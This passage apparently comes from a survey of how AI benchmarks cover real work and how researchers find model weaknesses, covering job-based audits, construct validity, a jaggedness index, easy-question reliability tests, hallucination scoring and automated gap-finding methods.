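A category counts as covered if it has even one example, which makes the result sensitive to labelling mistakes. If one label in ten is wrong, a few mislabelled programming tasks can make an empty category look covered. Measured coverage also depends on how many tasks are available. Wang and colleagues had nine public projects from the Remote Labor Index, which has 240, so the index's real coverage is probably higher than the table suggests.

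### Where the tasks are concentrated

By far the largest group of benchmark tasks belongs to computing and mathematics, mostly programming. The researchers calculate from government statistics that this job family accounts for 7.6% of US employment.

Several neglected fields are mostly digital, so physical work can't explain the imbalance. A language model classified each O*NET task as digital or physical, and the researchers combined the results for each job family. By this measure, management is 88% digital but has 1.4% of benchmark examples. Architecture and engineering is 71% digital and has 0.7%, and law is 70% digital and has 0.3%. These shares are percentages of 19,179, which is more than the number of labelled tasks, presumably because most tasks received more than one domain. Law's share is about 58 labels across all 43 benchmarks, but law still counts as covered.

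Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. Many of their tasks involve getting information or working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the researchers weight each occupation by how important the activity is to it. Few tasks involve interacting with other people, though most jobs involve it.

Tasks in the neglected fields also tend to be short. Wang and colleagues measured complexity by breaking recorded agent attempts into small steps and counting them. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had six steps or fewer. Implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm, by comparison, had 14. A benchmark of short legal tasks would count as covering legal work without testing whether an agent can handle a case.

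The researchers think benchmark designers favour programming mainly because its tasks are easy to describe in words and easy to check. The best argument for this focus is that agents can use software to do work in almost any field, so programming may be worth testing more than its share of employment suggests. That argument depends on programming skill carrying over to other fields. If it carries over to legal work, the lack of legal tests matters less, but finding out whether it does still requires a few legal tests.

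The results for physical work are weaker because the audit includes only two benchmarks of it. The researchers found that many robotics tests had no written instructions to label, or only simple ones such as "pick up trash".

### Choosing which work to test

Some benchmark designers have tried to cover a much wider range of jobs. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks were digital, after weighting the tasks by importance, relevance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

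Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task takes an expert about seven hours. For the 220 public tasks, other experts compared an AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's.

GDPval has only 30 tasks per occupation. By the rule of three, an agent that did all 30 well could still have a failure rate of up to about 10% in that occupation, and this bound assumes the tasks are a random sample of the work. GDPval also excludes work that needs proprietary software, personal data, a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication between people. Each task comes with its full context, whereas an employee often has to find out what is wanted. Performance fell when the tasks included less context.

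The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) from actual freelance projects instead. The researchers considered O*NET less suitable for this market because it describes long-term occupations, so they started from the 64 categories on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. They excluded work that is physical, takes time to show results (such as improving a site's search ranking) or is hard to inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). That left 43 categories, and the final 240 projects cover 23 of them. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

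These exclusions make testing practical, but they leave parts of real work untested. For example, Mazeika and colleagues dropped projects that need interaction with a client, and GDPval also leaves out communication, so the two benchmarks share some gaps even though both were built for breadth.

Their results were nevertheless far apart. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compares them. In February 2026 the best agent matched or beat the professional on 74% of GDPval tasks, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are longer and mostly call for visual or audio work, such as animating a pair of earbuds. The harness may also have held the agents back, because Photoshop and some other design programs don't run on the Linux desktop that one version used, so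 agents had to use less capable software. Either benchmark alone would have given a badly mistaken idea of how much digital work agents could do.

The freelance score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes the newer result to Claude Fable 5 and gives 8.3% for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8. Agents still fail most of the jobs, but figures from early 2026 are already out of date.

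Kan and colleagues think breadth is the wrong goal. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use the strongest models profitably. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells industry research to customers who have more reason than most people to care where the revenue will be.

GDPx tests agents on very hard tasks in eleven domains. The best model scores 12% overall, and nearly every model scores zero in finance and law. Because the tasks are so hard, a law firm can learn little from these zeros about whether an agent can do routine legal work. The scores also mix ability with willingness. Safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, lower some models' results in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without those three domains.

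The two sides differ less than this suggests. GDPval also chooses occupations by money, but uses present wages instead of expected AI revenue. GDPx includes law and chip design, both from fields that Wang and colleagues found neglected. There is a good case for using a few hard domains to track the best models, but they are a poor choice for finding gaps, since people will bring agents insurance claims even if AI companies make more money in other fields.

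How often users encounter a failure depends on how often they give agents that kind of work. Records of real use would therefore be a better basis for weighting gaps by importance than employment or revenue. But these records would underrepresent work that agents have done badly, because people stop giving it to them.

### What a score on a work task measures

Choosing the right job for a benchmark doesn't guarantee that the grader checks the important part of the work. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose that designers report the activity a task represents, the conditions under which the agent works, what it has to produce, and which part of that product the score checks. To define the activities, they grouped O*NET task statements into 18 categories, such as analysis, inspection and record-keeping. They prefer activities to occupations because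 one occupation involves many kinds of work and the same kind occurs in many occupations.

Hua and colleagues' best example comes from APEX-SWE, a programming benchmark. The agent has to write a script that uploads a list of users from a file to cloud storage. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, but none compares that file with the original. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed. Adding one check made them fail, while the correct script still passed.

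They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type and found 13 in which an agent could alter the content and still pass. They confirmed this for two of the tasks by running faulty scripts and relied on reading the code for the rest. This shows that the benchmark would miss such mistakes, not that agents make them. An audit by category would count the upload task as record-keeping, even though its test doesn't check the records.

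Hua and colleagues call this kind of omission an evaluation gap, meaning that the grading leaves out something that the task asked for or that the benchmark is presented as testing. They distinguish it from a scope boundary, where the benchmark stops by design. For example, one GDPval task asks for a form for assessing the risk of grant applicants. In a real office, somebody would also have to approve and archive the form, but GDPval isn't presented as testing that. Designers can fix an evaluation gap by adding a check, whereas readers have to avoid drawing conclusions about work beyond a scope boundary.

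The problem is one of construct validity, psychologists' more general term for the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or gave a margin of uncertainty. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid.

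How designers choose tasks matters most for finding gaps. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their tasks, while 12.3% relied entirely on easily available data. The statistical limits on unseen failures assume random sampling, so they don't apply to most of these benchmarks. Convenient data can also hide weaknesses. For example, AIME, an American mathematics contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model can do well on them and still struggle with larger numbers.

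Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, that designers precisely define the ability they want to measure, separate it from other demands such as formatting, sample tasks representatively and analyse the errors. The review includes papers only up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

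Researchers can also test validity by comparing benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematical reasoning, which has many benchmarks. If they all measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity), and the scores should distinguish that ability from different ones (discriminant validity). This check needs several benchmarks for each ability, so it is least available in fields with few of them.

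### Weaknesses that no list of jobs contains

Coverage depends on what the tests include, not on whether agents pass them. An audit like the one by Wang and colleagues can therefore find work that benchmarks don't test, but it can't show what agents are unable to do.

An audit is also limited by the list it uses. O*NET describes what employers need from people, so it is unlikely to mention things that anyone can do, such as reading a clock, and it doesn't account for failures that people rarely have. Bean and colleagues point out that human exams rarely ask the same question in several wordings, although a small change of wording can alter a model's answer. A benchmark that included every task in O*NET, each worded once, would not reveal that weakness. A more detailed list of jobs would still be based on the ways people are expected to fail, but researchers can avoid some of this bias by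 taking their categories from a model's internal features instead.

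## Ability profiles, reliability tests and tests of missing knowledge

Lists of jobs miss some weaknesses, such as trouble reading clocks. Researchers can look for these by testing the abilities that psychologists measure in people, or by asking easy questions about skills too basic to appear in a job description. They can also measure a model's knowledge of each subject and check whether its answers indicate when that knowledge is missing.

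### An index of unevenness

It is hard to compare 13 out of 15 in a mathematics contest with 41% on a set of visual puzzles, because the tests differ in difficulty. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, get round this by measuring each score against people's scores on the same test. If a model scores *x*<sub>i</sub> on task *i*, and people's scores have mean μ<sub>i</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>i</sub>, then

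*z*<sub>i</sub> = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>)/σ<sub>i</sub>

is the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below average. Models are so far ahead of people at some tasks that a single one could swamp all the others. The researchers therefore clip the scores, which means they replace anything above 3 with 3 and anything below −3 with −3. (They also suggest other limits.) The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores *z*′<sub>i</sub> across the *N* tasks:

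*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*z*′<sub>i</sub> − *z̄*′)<sup>2</sup>],

where *z̄*′ is their average. A model that is two standard deviations worse than people at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations better. The index is a measure of unevenness, not of ability.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate this with two Gemini models and two tests: the AIME mathematics contest and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples.

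| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Average *z*′ | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8 points) | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, *z* = 1.99 | 41%, *z* = −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, *z* = 2.29 | 75%, *z* = 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two scores. This is (1.99 + 1.02)/2 ≈ 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is better at both tasks, and its scores are more even because it improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

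Adding a task to the list can change which model counts as more uneven, even if the models themselves stay the same. Suppose the index included a hypothetical third task, such as reading clocks, on which both models are at least three standard deviations below people. Both would get a clipped score of −3, and the index would rise to 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model would now be the more uneven one, because it scores higher than the older model on mathematics and puzzles but the same on clocks.

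The index also depends on the highest score each test allows. A perfect AIME score of 15 is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, but a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score is only 1.57 above it. A model that made no mistakes on either test would therefore have an index of about 0.47 instead of 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the maximum AIME score, so almost any large improvement would have had to be on ARC-AGI-1 and would have made the model look smoother.

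The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. In mathematics, Morris and colleagues compare them with experts, because students have to qualify for AIME, but in visual reasoning they compare them with ordinary people. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would give indices of about 2.0 and 1.3. Good data on people can be hard to get. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives the example of ReliabilityBench, a test that 189 people in the US and the UK took. Its data contain no information about individual participants, so researchers can't use it to compare a model with a particular group, such as people with a degree.

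The list of *z*-scores is much more useful than the index for finding gaps. But its scores are clipped at −3, so a model that improves from eight standard deviations below the human average to four shows no progress. Morris and colleagues present their example as an illustration and leave measuring real models to future work. They also suggest comparing a model's measured profile with the strengths and weaknesses its users notice. If users keep running into a weakness that isn't in the profile, they may be writing poor prompts, or the benchmarks may not represent what people use the model for, which would be a test gap.

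### Profiles based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its tasks from psychology. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, so 100% would mean AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from the results of many human intelligence tests. The theory places a general factor above broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems or processing visual information. These broad abilities are divided into more than 80 narrow ones.

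GPT-5's scores varied widely across the ten abilities that make up its 57% total. It had full marks for two abilities, between 3% and 9% for seven others, and zero for storing long-term memories, so it could not retain what it learned for later use. The standard deviation of its ten scores was 3.1 points, compared with 2.7 for GPT-4. By this rough measure, the newer model was slightly more uneven. Morris and colleagues found the opposite for Gemini, though they used different scales and tasks.

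The main advantage of starting from a theory is that it makes researchers test abilities they might otherwise overlook. Most benchmarks start each task afresh, so they don't test whether a model can remember anything from the previous one. Their results alone would not have shown that GPT-5 couldn't.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, praises this one for building on a century of human testing and for stating exactly which people it compares models with. But it notes that the definition doesn't specify whether an ability counts if the model shows it only when prompted. This can change a profile a lot, since a reduced prompt roughly halved Claude's score on the eye charts. The definition also leaves out autonomous action, so a model with an excellent profile could still be a poor agent if it tends to lose track of long tasks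 or stop too early.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a version of the psychologists' theory with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch, bodily movement and the speed of physical actions. The ten abilities in the AGI profile are ones that a model can show on a computer, so the profile leaves out some of the abilities involved in putting laundry into a washing machine, as in the humanoid robot test.

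A deeper problem is that psychologists grouped these abilities by how people's scores correlate, and we don't know whether models' scores correlate in the same way. People who do well on one test of visual processing tend to do well on others, so a few tests can represent the whole ability. But a model can describe a photograph in detail and misread the clock in it, which would be strange in a person. A profile that tests vision without clocks will miss this weakness, and in one that includes them, clocks will make up only a small part of the 10% for vision.

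Morris and colleagues prefer between ten and twenty categories, because fewer would hide important differences and more would be hard to take in. They also consider practical skills as an alternative to human abilities. A company choosing a model for legal work would find a score for that work easier to use than one for memory or reasoning. However, one European classification lists about 14,000 skills, and any shorter selection would be somewhat arbitrary. They also warn that a profile of human abilities may miss skills that people don't have, and that nobody has yet shown that a high score on such abilities leads to good performance in real work.

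### Very easy questions, asked several times

Google researchers took nearly the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Some of the questions include pictures. One picture shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must name the color of the third letter of each word.

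The questions come in 136 families, each made up of four closely related versions of one task. The models answer each question several times, and the researchers count a family as fully solved only if the model gets every version right in every run. They call this measure family pass^4.

The best five models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right (pass@1). Each gave at least one correct answer in every family, so their family pass@4 was 100%. But their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, family pass@4 was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than family pass^4.

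The mistakes must be concentrated in some of the families. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, its chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right (four runs of four versions) would be 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 61%. The actual average was far higher. The models are probably very reliable at most of these tasks and have trouble with a few.

Many of the best models' failures are likely due to inconsistent use of skills they already have. But their perfect family pass@4 doesn't show that they have all the necessary skills, because a correct guess also counts as a success. If a question has five plausible answers, a model that guesses at random has a 59% chance of getting it right at least once in four attempts. This could happen in tasks like counting mugs.

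Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text and symbols. The 73% depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures, so it doesn't measure how often models misperceive them. Humanity's Sixth Sense also pointed to a weakness in visual perception.

Kelly and colleagues left out tools and harnesses so that the results would reflect only the model. Small errors matter more for an agent, because one long task can involve many simple steps. If an agent has to read 20 screens and reads each one correctly 97% of the time, it would read all 20 correctly in about 54% of attempts, assuming its mistakes are independent. Some of those mistakes will be harmless, and a good agent will catch others.

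### Questions chosen because models failed them

We can't use the exam to estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. Kelly and colleagues started each family with a seed question and kept it only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They selected the seeds in May and June 2026, using two Gemini models, two Claude models and GPT-5.5.

For example, if models fail on one everyday question in 100 and researchers build an exam from only those failures, models might do very badly on the exam even though users get a wrong answer only about 1% of the time. To estimate the everyday error rate from exam scores, researchers would need to know how many questions the models passed during selection and how often people ask each kind of question.

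Some seeds will also have passed the filter by chance. The panel made 20 attempts at each question. If each attempt has a 2% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. About a third of the questions that models answer correctly 98% of the time would therefore pass the filter.

The filter also makes it harder to measure progress. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Some of this progress is surely real, but the exam uses questions that the panel's models in particular had trouble with, so a later model with different weaknesses would probably have done better than they did even if it was no better overall.

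Every seed also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail. These rules are good for collecting failures that shouldn't happen, but they exclude unsurprising failures and any that take professional knowledge to recognise. The questions are unevenly spread, with 13 families on following strict instructions but only three on basic arithmetic and two on cause and effect. A model that solves all three arithmetic families may still have trouble with other arithmetic.

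### Wrong answers and admitted ignorance

Answering Humanity's First Exam takes very little knowledge. To find out which facts a model is missing, researchers use closed-book tests, which it must answer from memory, without tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers' firm, Artificial Analysis, tests and compares AI models.

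One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. A model can also decline to answer, and the instructions tell it that this is better than getting the answer wrong. If *c* answers are correct, *p* partly correct and *i* incorrect, and the model declines *a* questions, then

score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

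The score runs from −100 to 100. A right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, so if a model estimates its probability of being right as *q*, it can expect to gain 2*q* − 1 points on average by answering. It should therefore answer only when *q* is above 50%. Jackson and colleagues consider reducing the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point, which would lower this threshold to one in three. The penalty should be higher where mistakes do more harm. With a penalty of nine points, for example, a model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. Models aren't given the exact penalty in this test, so the score depends partly on how cautiously they interpret the instructions.

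Jackson and colleagues also report the hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly that it answered wrongly, or *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*). We can work out the breakdown of each model's answers from this rate and its score. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy but third overall. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's hallucination rate as 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The table adds two newer models from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test. Most of the percentages are approximate because we calculated them from the published figures.

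| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (original test) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (original test) | 46% | 20% | 35% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (revised test) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (revised test) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.7, but when it didn't have the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Similarly, on the revised test, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score because it gives so few wrong answers. A lawyer who intends to check everything might prefer Claude Fable 5.1 because it is right more often, while Gemini 4 Carbon would be safer for an agent working alone.

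When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the highest score was 4.8. The highest score is now 54, even though the revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores. The improvement doesn't seem to come from companies training their models on the 10% of questions that are public, because scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

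A model with a good overall score can still be weak in particular subjects. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in both health and science. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science. The full test averages about 143 questions per topic, enough to measure accuracy on a topic to within about eight percentage points. The public part has only about 14 per topic, and Jackson and colleagues warn against using it to compare topics.

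GPT-5 wrote and revised the test's questions from published sources, and the developers filtered them by difficulty using models from several companies. The 59% accuracy therefore applies only to hard specialist questions, and would be much higher for the facts that most people ask about.

### How well models recognise what they don't know

A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining the questions it would get wrong, or by declining most questions. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on the Artificial Analysis page for September 2026, though it is far smaller than the leading models. It presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly, and may also have declined many that it could.

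A model that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong would have a score of 20 and a hallucination rate of 100%. If it declined half of the questions at random, it would get 30 right and 20 wrong. Its hallucination rate would fall to 20/70, or 29%, but its score would fall to 10. If it declined exactly the 40 questions it would have got wrong, its score would rise to 60. The hallucination rate improves in both cases, but the score improves only if the model declines the questions it is likely to get wrong.

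This skill doesn't always go with general ability. In March 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 48 on an index of overall performance, while the leading models scored 57. But The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that when the model didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one only 22% of the time, a record at that point. Several models have since done better. Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% on the revised test, although its overall score isn't among the top three.

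Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, Scale AI calculates a calibration error from models' stated confidence. The usual method sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and takes the root mean square of these differences, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 60 right, and another 100 with 50% confidence and gets 50 right. Its errors are 30 points and 0 points, so its calibration error is √(½ × 30² + ½ × 0²), or about 21 points.

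Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

### Looking up missing facts

Missing knowledge is less serious for an agent than for a model without tools, as long as the agent detects when it needs to look something up. Suppose an agent can answer 60% of its questions correctly from memory, and a search gives the right answer 95% of the time. If it searches for the other 40%, it will be right on 60% + 0.95 × 40% = 98% of questions. If it detects only half of the questions it can't answer from memory, it will be right on 79% and give confident wrong answers to another 20%. Searching for every answer would be slow and expensive, and in this example it would sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

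Jackson and colleagues therefore think that a model with modest knowledge but good awareness of its limits may work well in agents. One of their examples is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. They also point out that searching takes some knowledge. An agent that doesn't recognise an abbreviation may search for the wrong thing.

Even with search, answers are far from 95% reliable in harder conversations. The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the rate of errors in the references themselves from 38.6% to 7%,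 and the rate at which answers contained claims that the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. The model had usually found a real source but then added details of its own. These results are for an older model, and newer ones may well be better.

Some newer tests directly test a model's decision to use a tool. Artificial Analysis's Decision Index includes When2Call, a test of tool calling from NVIDIA, and multiple-choice questions that a model can decline to answer. The index also checks whether a model makes the same decision after testers reorder or reword the options. An agent whose decision to search depends on how a question is worded will miss some gaps in its knowledge, even if its average results are good.

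### The same fact in another language

A model may be able to give a fact in one language but not in another, for instance because it learned the fact only from Japanese documents. AA-Omniscience can't detect this because all its questions are in English. Many of its sources also come from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding other languages and regions in a later version.

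Global-MMLU-Lite, which Artificial Analysis also uses, tests knowledge and reasoning in a range of languages, but average scores in each language are not enough to find this kind of gap. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Swahili. It might answer 60% correctly in both languages and another 10% only in English. Or it might answer 45% correctly in both, 25% only in English and 15% only in Swahili. The averages are the same, but in the second case 40% of the questions are answered correctly in only one language. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask about the same facts in both languages and compare the answers one by one. They also need to check that the model understood the question, because a mistake in Swahili could be due to poor Swahili instead of a missing fact.

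An agent could avoid some of these gaps by translating the question or searching in another language, but it would first have to infer that the answer might be easier to find in that language.

### Categories chosen beforehand

In all these designs, people decide what to test before they measure anything. Morris and colleagues' index needs a list of tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from a theory of human abilities. Jackson and colleagues chose their six domains for economic importance, heavy use of AI and the need for factual precision. A model that knew almost nothing about sport or cooking could do very well on their test.

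Kelly and colleagues came closest to letting models' failures determine the categories. They collected examples of failures that people had posted on social media, expanded these into 500 pilot questions, and grouped the questions into 23 narrow abilities. Three of the 23, including reasoning by analogy, have no questions in the final exam. Readers can see those omissions in the list of categories, but they can't use it to find a weakness that no user had posted about. Until 15 December, Google is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. Some of these may fit none of the existing categories, though people are likely to try mostly the kinds of question they already know cause trouble.

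## Searching for weaknesses automatically

A program can look for weaknesses that nobody has listed. Some methods search a model's existing benchmark results for groups of questions on which it did badly. Others have one model write new questions for a second model, then write more like the ones the second model got wrong. Searching old results takes little effort but can only reveal weaknesses that some benchmark question already touches on. Writing new questions can reveal others, although a model that writes its own answer key will sometimes get the answers wrong.

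### Concepts from inside the model

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories from a model's internal activity. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and each number usually contributes to many unrelated ideas, so the lists are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Ideally, each item corresponds to one concept. Another model then labels the items, for example "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has more than 45,000 concepts.

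Their method, called Competency Gaps, runs every benchmark question through the model and records how active each concept is. Let *a*<sub>c,i</sub> be the average activity of concept *c* per token of question *i*. (Averaging stops long questions from counting more than short ones.) The coverage of concept *c* in a benchmark is

coverage = Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>c,i</sub> / (average of Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>k,i</sub> over all concepts *k*).

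A coverage of 1 means that the concept is as active in the benchmark as the average concept. If *m*<sub>i</sub> is the model's score on question *i*, from 0 to 1, then its performance on the concept is

performance = Σ<sub>i</sub> *m*<sub>i</sub>*a*<sub>c,i</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>c,i</sub>.

This is an average score that gives more weight to questions in which the concept is more active. Suppose the cooking-time concept is active in only three questions, at levels of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model gets the first one wrong and the other two right, its performance on cooking times is (0.3 + 0.1)/1.0, or 40%. The researchers then average both measures over all the benchmarks, giving each benchmark equal weight. A benchmark in which the concept is never active counts as zero for coverage and is left out of the performance average.

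They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, and ethics and bias. A few concepts had very high coverage, including one for English Premier League football, while most had little. All ten benchmarks lacked 314 concepts (about 1%), including regulatory compliance and an assistant explaining why it needs more information.

Some of these omissions are unsurprising because the formula measures activity in the text of the questions, and exam questions rarely contain an assistant explaining itself. Individual benchmarks lack far more concepts (at least 30% in all but one case), but many concepts are irrelevant to a given benchmark, as football is to a mathematics test. Bohacek and colleagues used a model as a judge, and it rated between 4.9% and 34.5% of the concepts as relevant, depending on the benchmark.

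The method is most useful when it identifies a specific gap that a designer can check. SWE-bench tests agents on fixing software. Compilation and computer security were among its least covered concepts, and none of its twelve source projects is a compiler or a security tool. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, did not cover the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The performance scores are harder to interpret. Llama's weakest concepts included declining inappropriate requests, historical dates, palindromes and the addition sign. But the addition sign concept may be most active in the hardest mathematics problems, in which case Llama could score poorly on it and still be good at adding. Bohacek and colleagues call this the hard-question confound and haven't corrected for it. The concept labels can also be misleading. One weak concept was labelled as adjusting the contrast of images,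 but Llama 3.1 8B can't process images. The concept was active on text about image editing, such as Photoshop scripts and tutorials.

The researchers count the method's recovery of known weaknesses, such as trouble with dates and palindromes, as validation. But with more than 45,000 concepts to choose from, some of the lowest scores are likely to match a known weakness by chance. Repeating the analysis gives better evidence. The researchers reran it 100 times, dropping a random 20% of the questions each time, and the scores barely changed, with standard deviations of 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. A dictionary from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, gave similar themes, though the individual concepts didn't match one for one.

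The method cannot detect a concept that the autoencoder lacks. If a model never learned to distinguish an hour hand from a minute hand, its dictionary would have no entry for the distinction, so the method would not flag it as missing. A dictionary from another model would help only if that model had learned the concept.

### A tree of skills

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its categories from the benchmark questions. A language model first describes the skill that each question requires. A second model converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar skills have similar lists. A clustering program then divides the questions into groups and keeps dividing them until each branch ends in a single question. Finally, a language model names the branches, starting with the smallest.

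On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions right on the branch for counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% on the branch for using trigonometry in geometry. The developer picks a threshold, such as 60% accuracy, and EvalTree uses a statistical test to check whether the model's accuracy on each branch is significantly below it. EvalTree reports a branch as weak only if all its larger sub-branches are also below the threshold. Otherwise it looks further down the tree. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic, for example, it would be misleading to report that the model is weak at algebra as a whole, because the developer needs to know that the problem is abstract algebra.

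Zeng and colleagues test many branches of the tree without correcting for the number of tests. If 200 branches all had a true accuracy exactly at the threshold, up to ten would look weak by chance at the usual 5% level. They suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold. They also tested the weak branches on new questions, and accuracy was generally below the threshold, so most of the weaknesses were probably real. Training data written for the weak branches raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as data written for mathematics in general.

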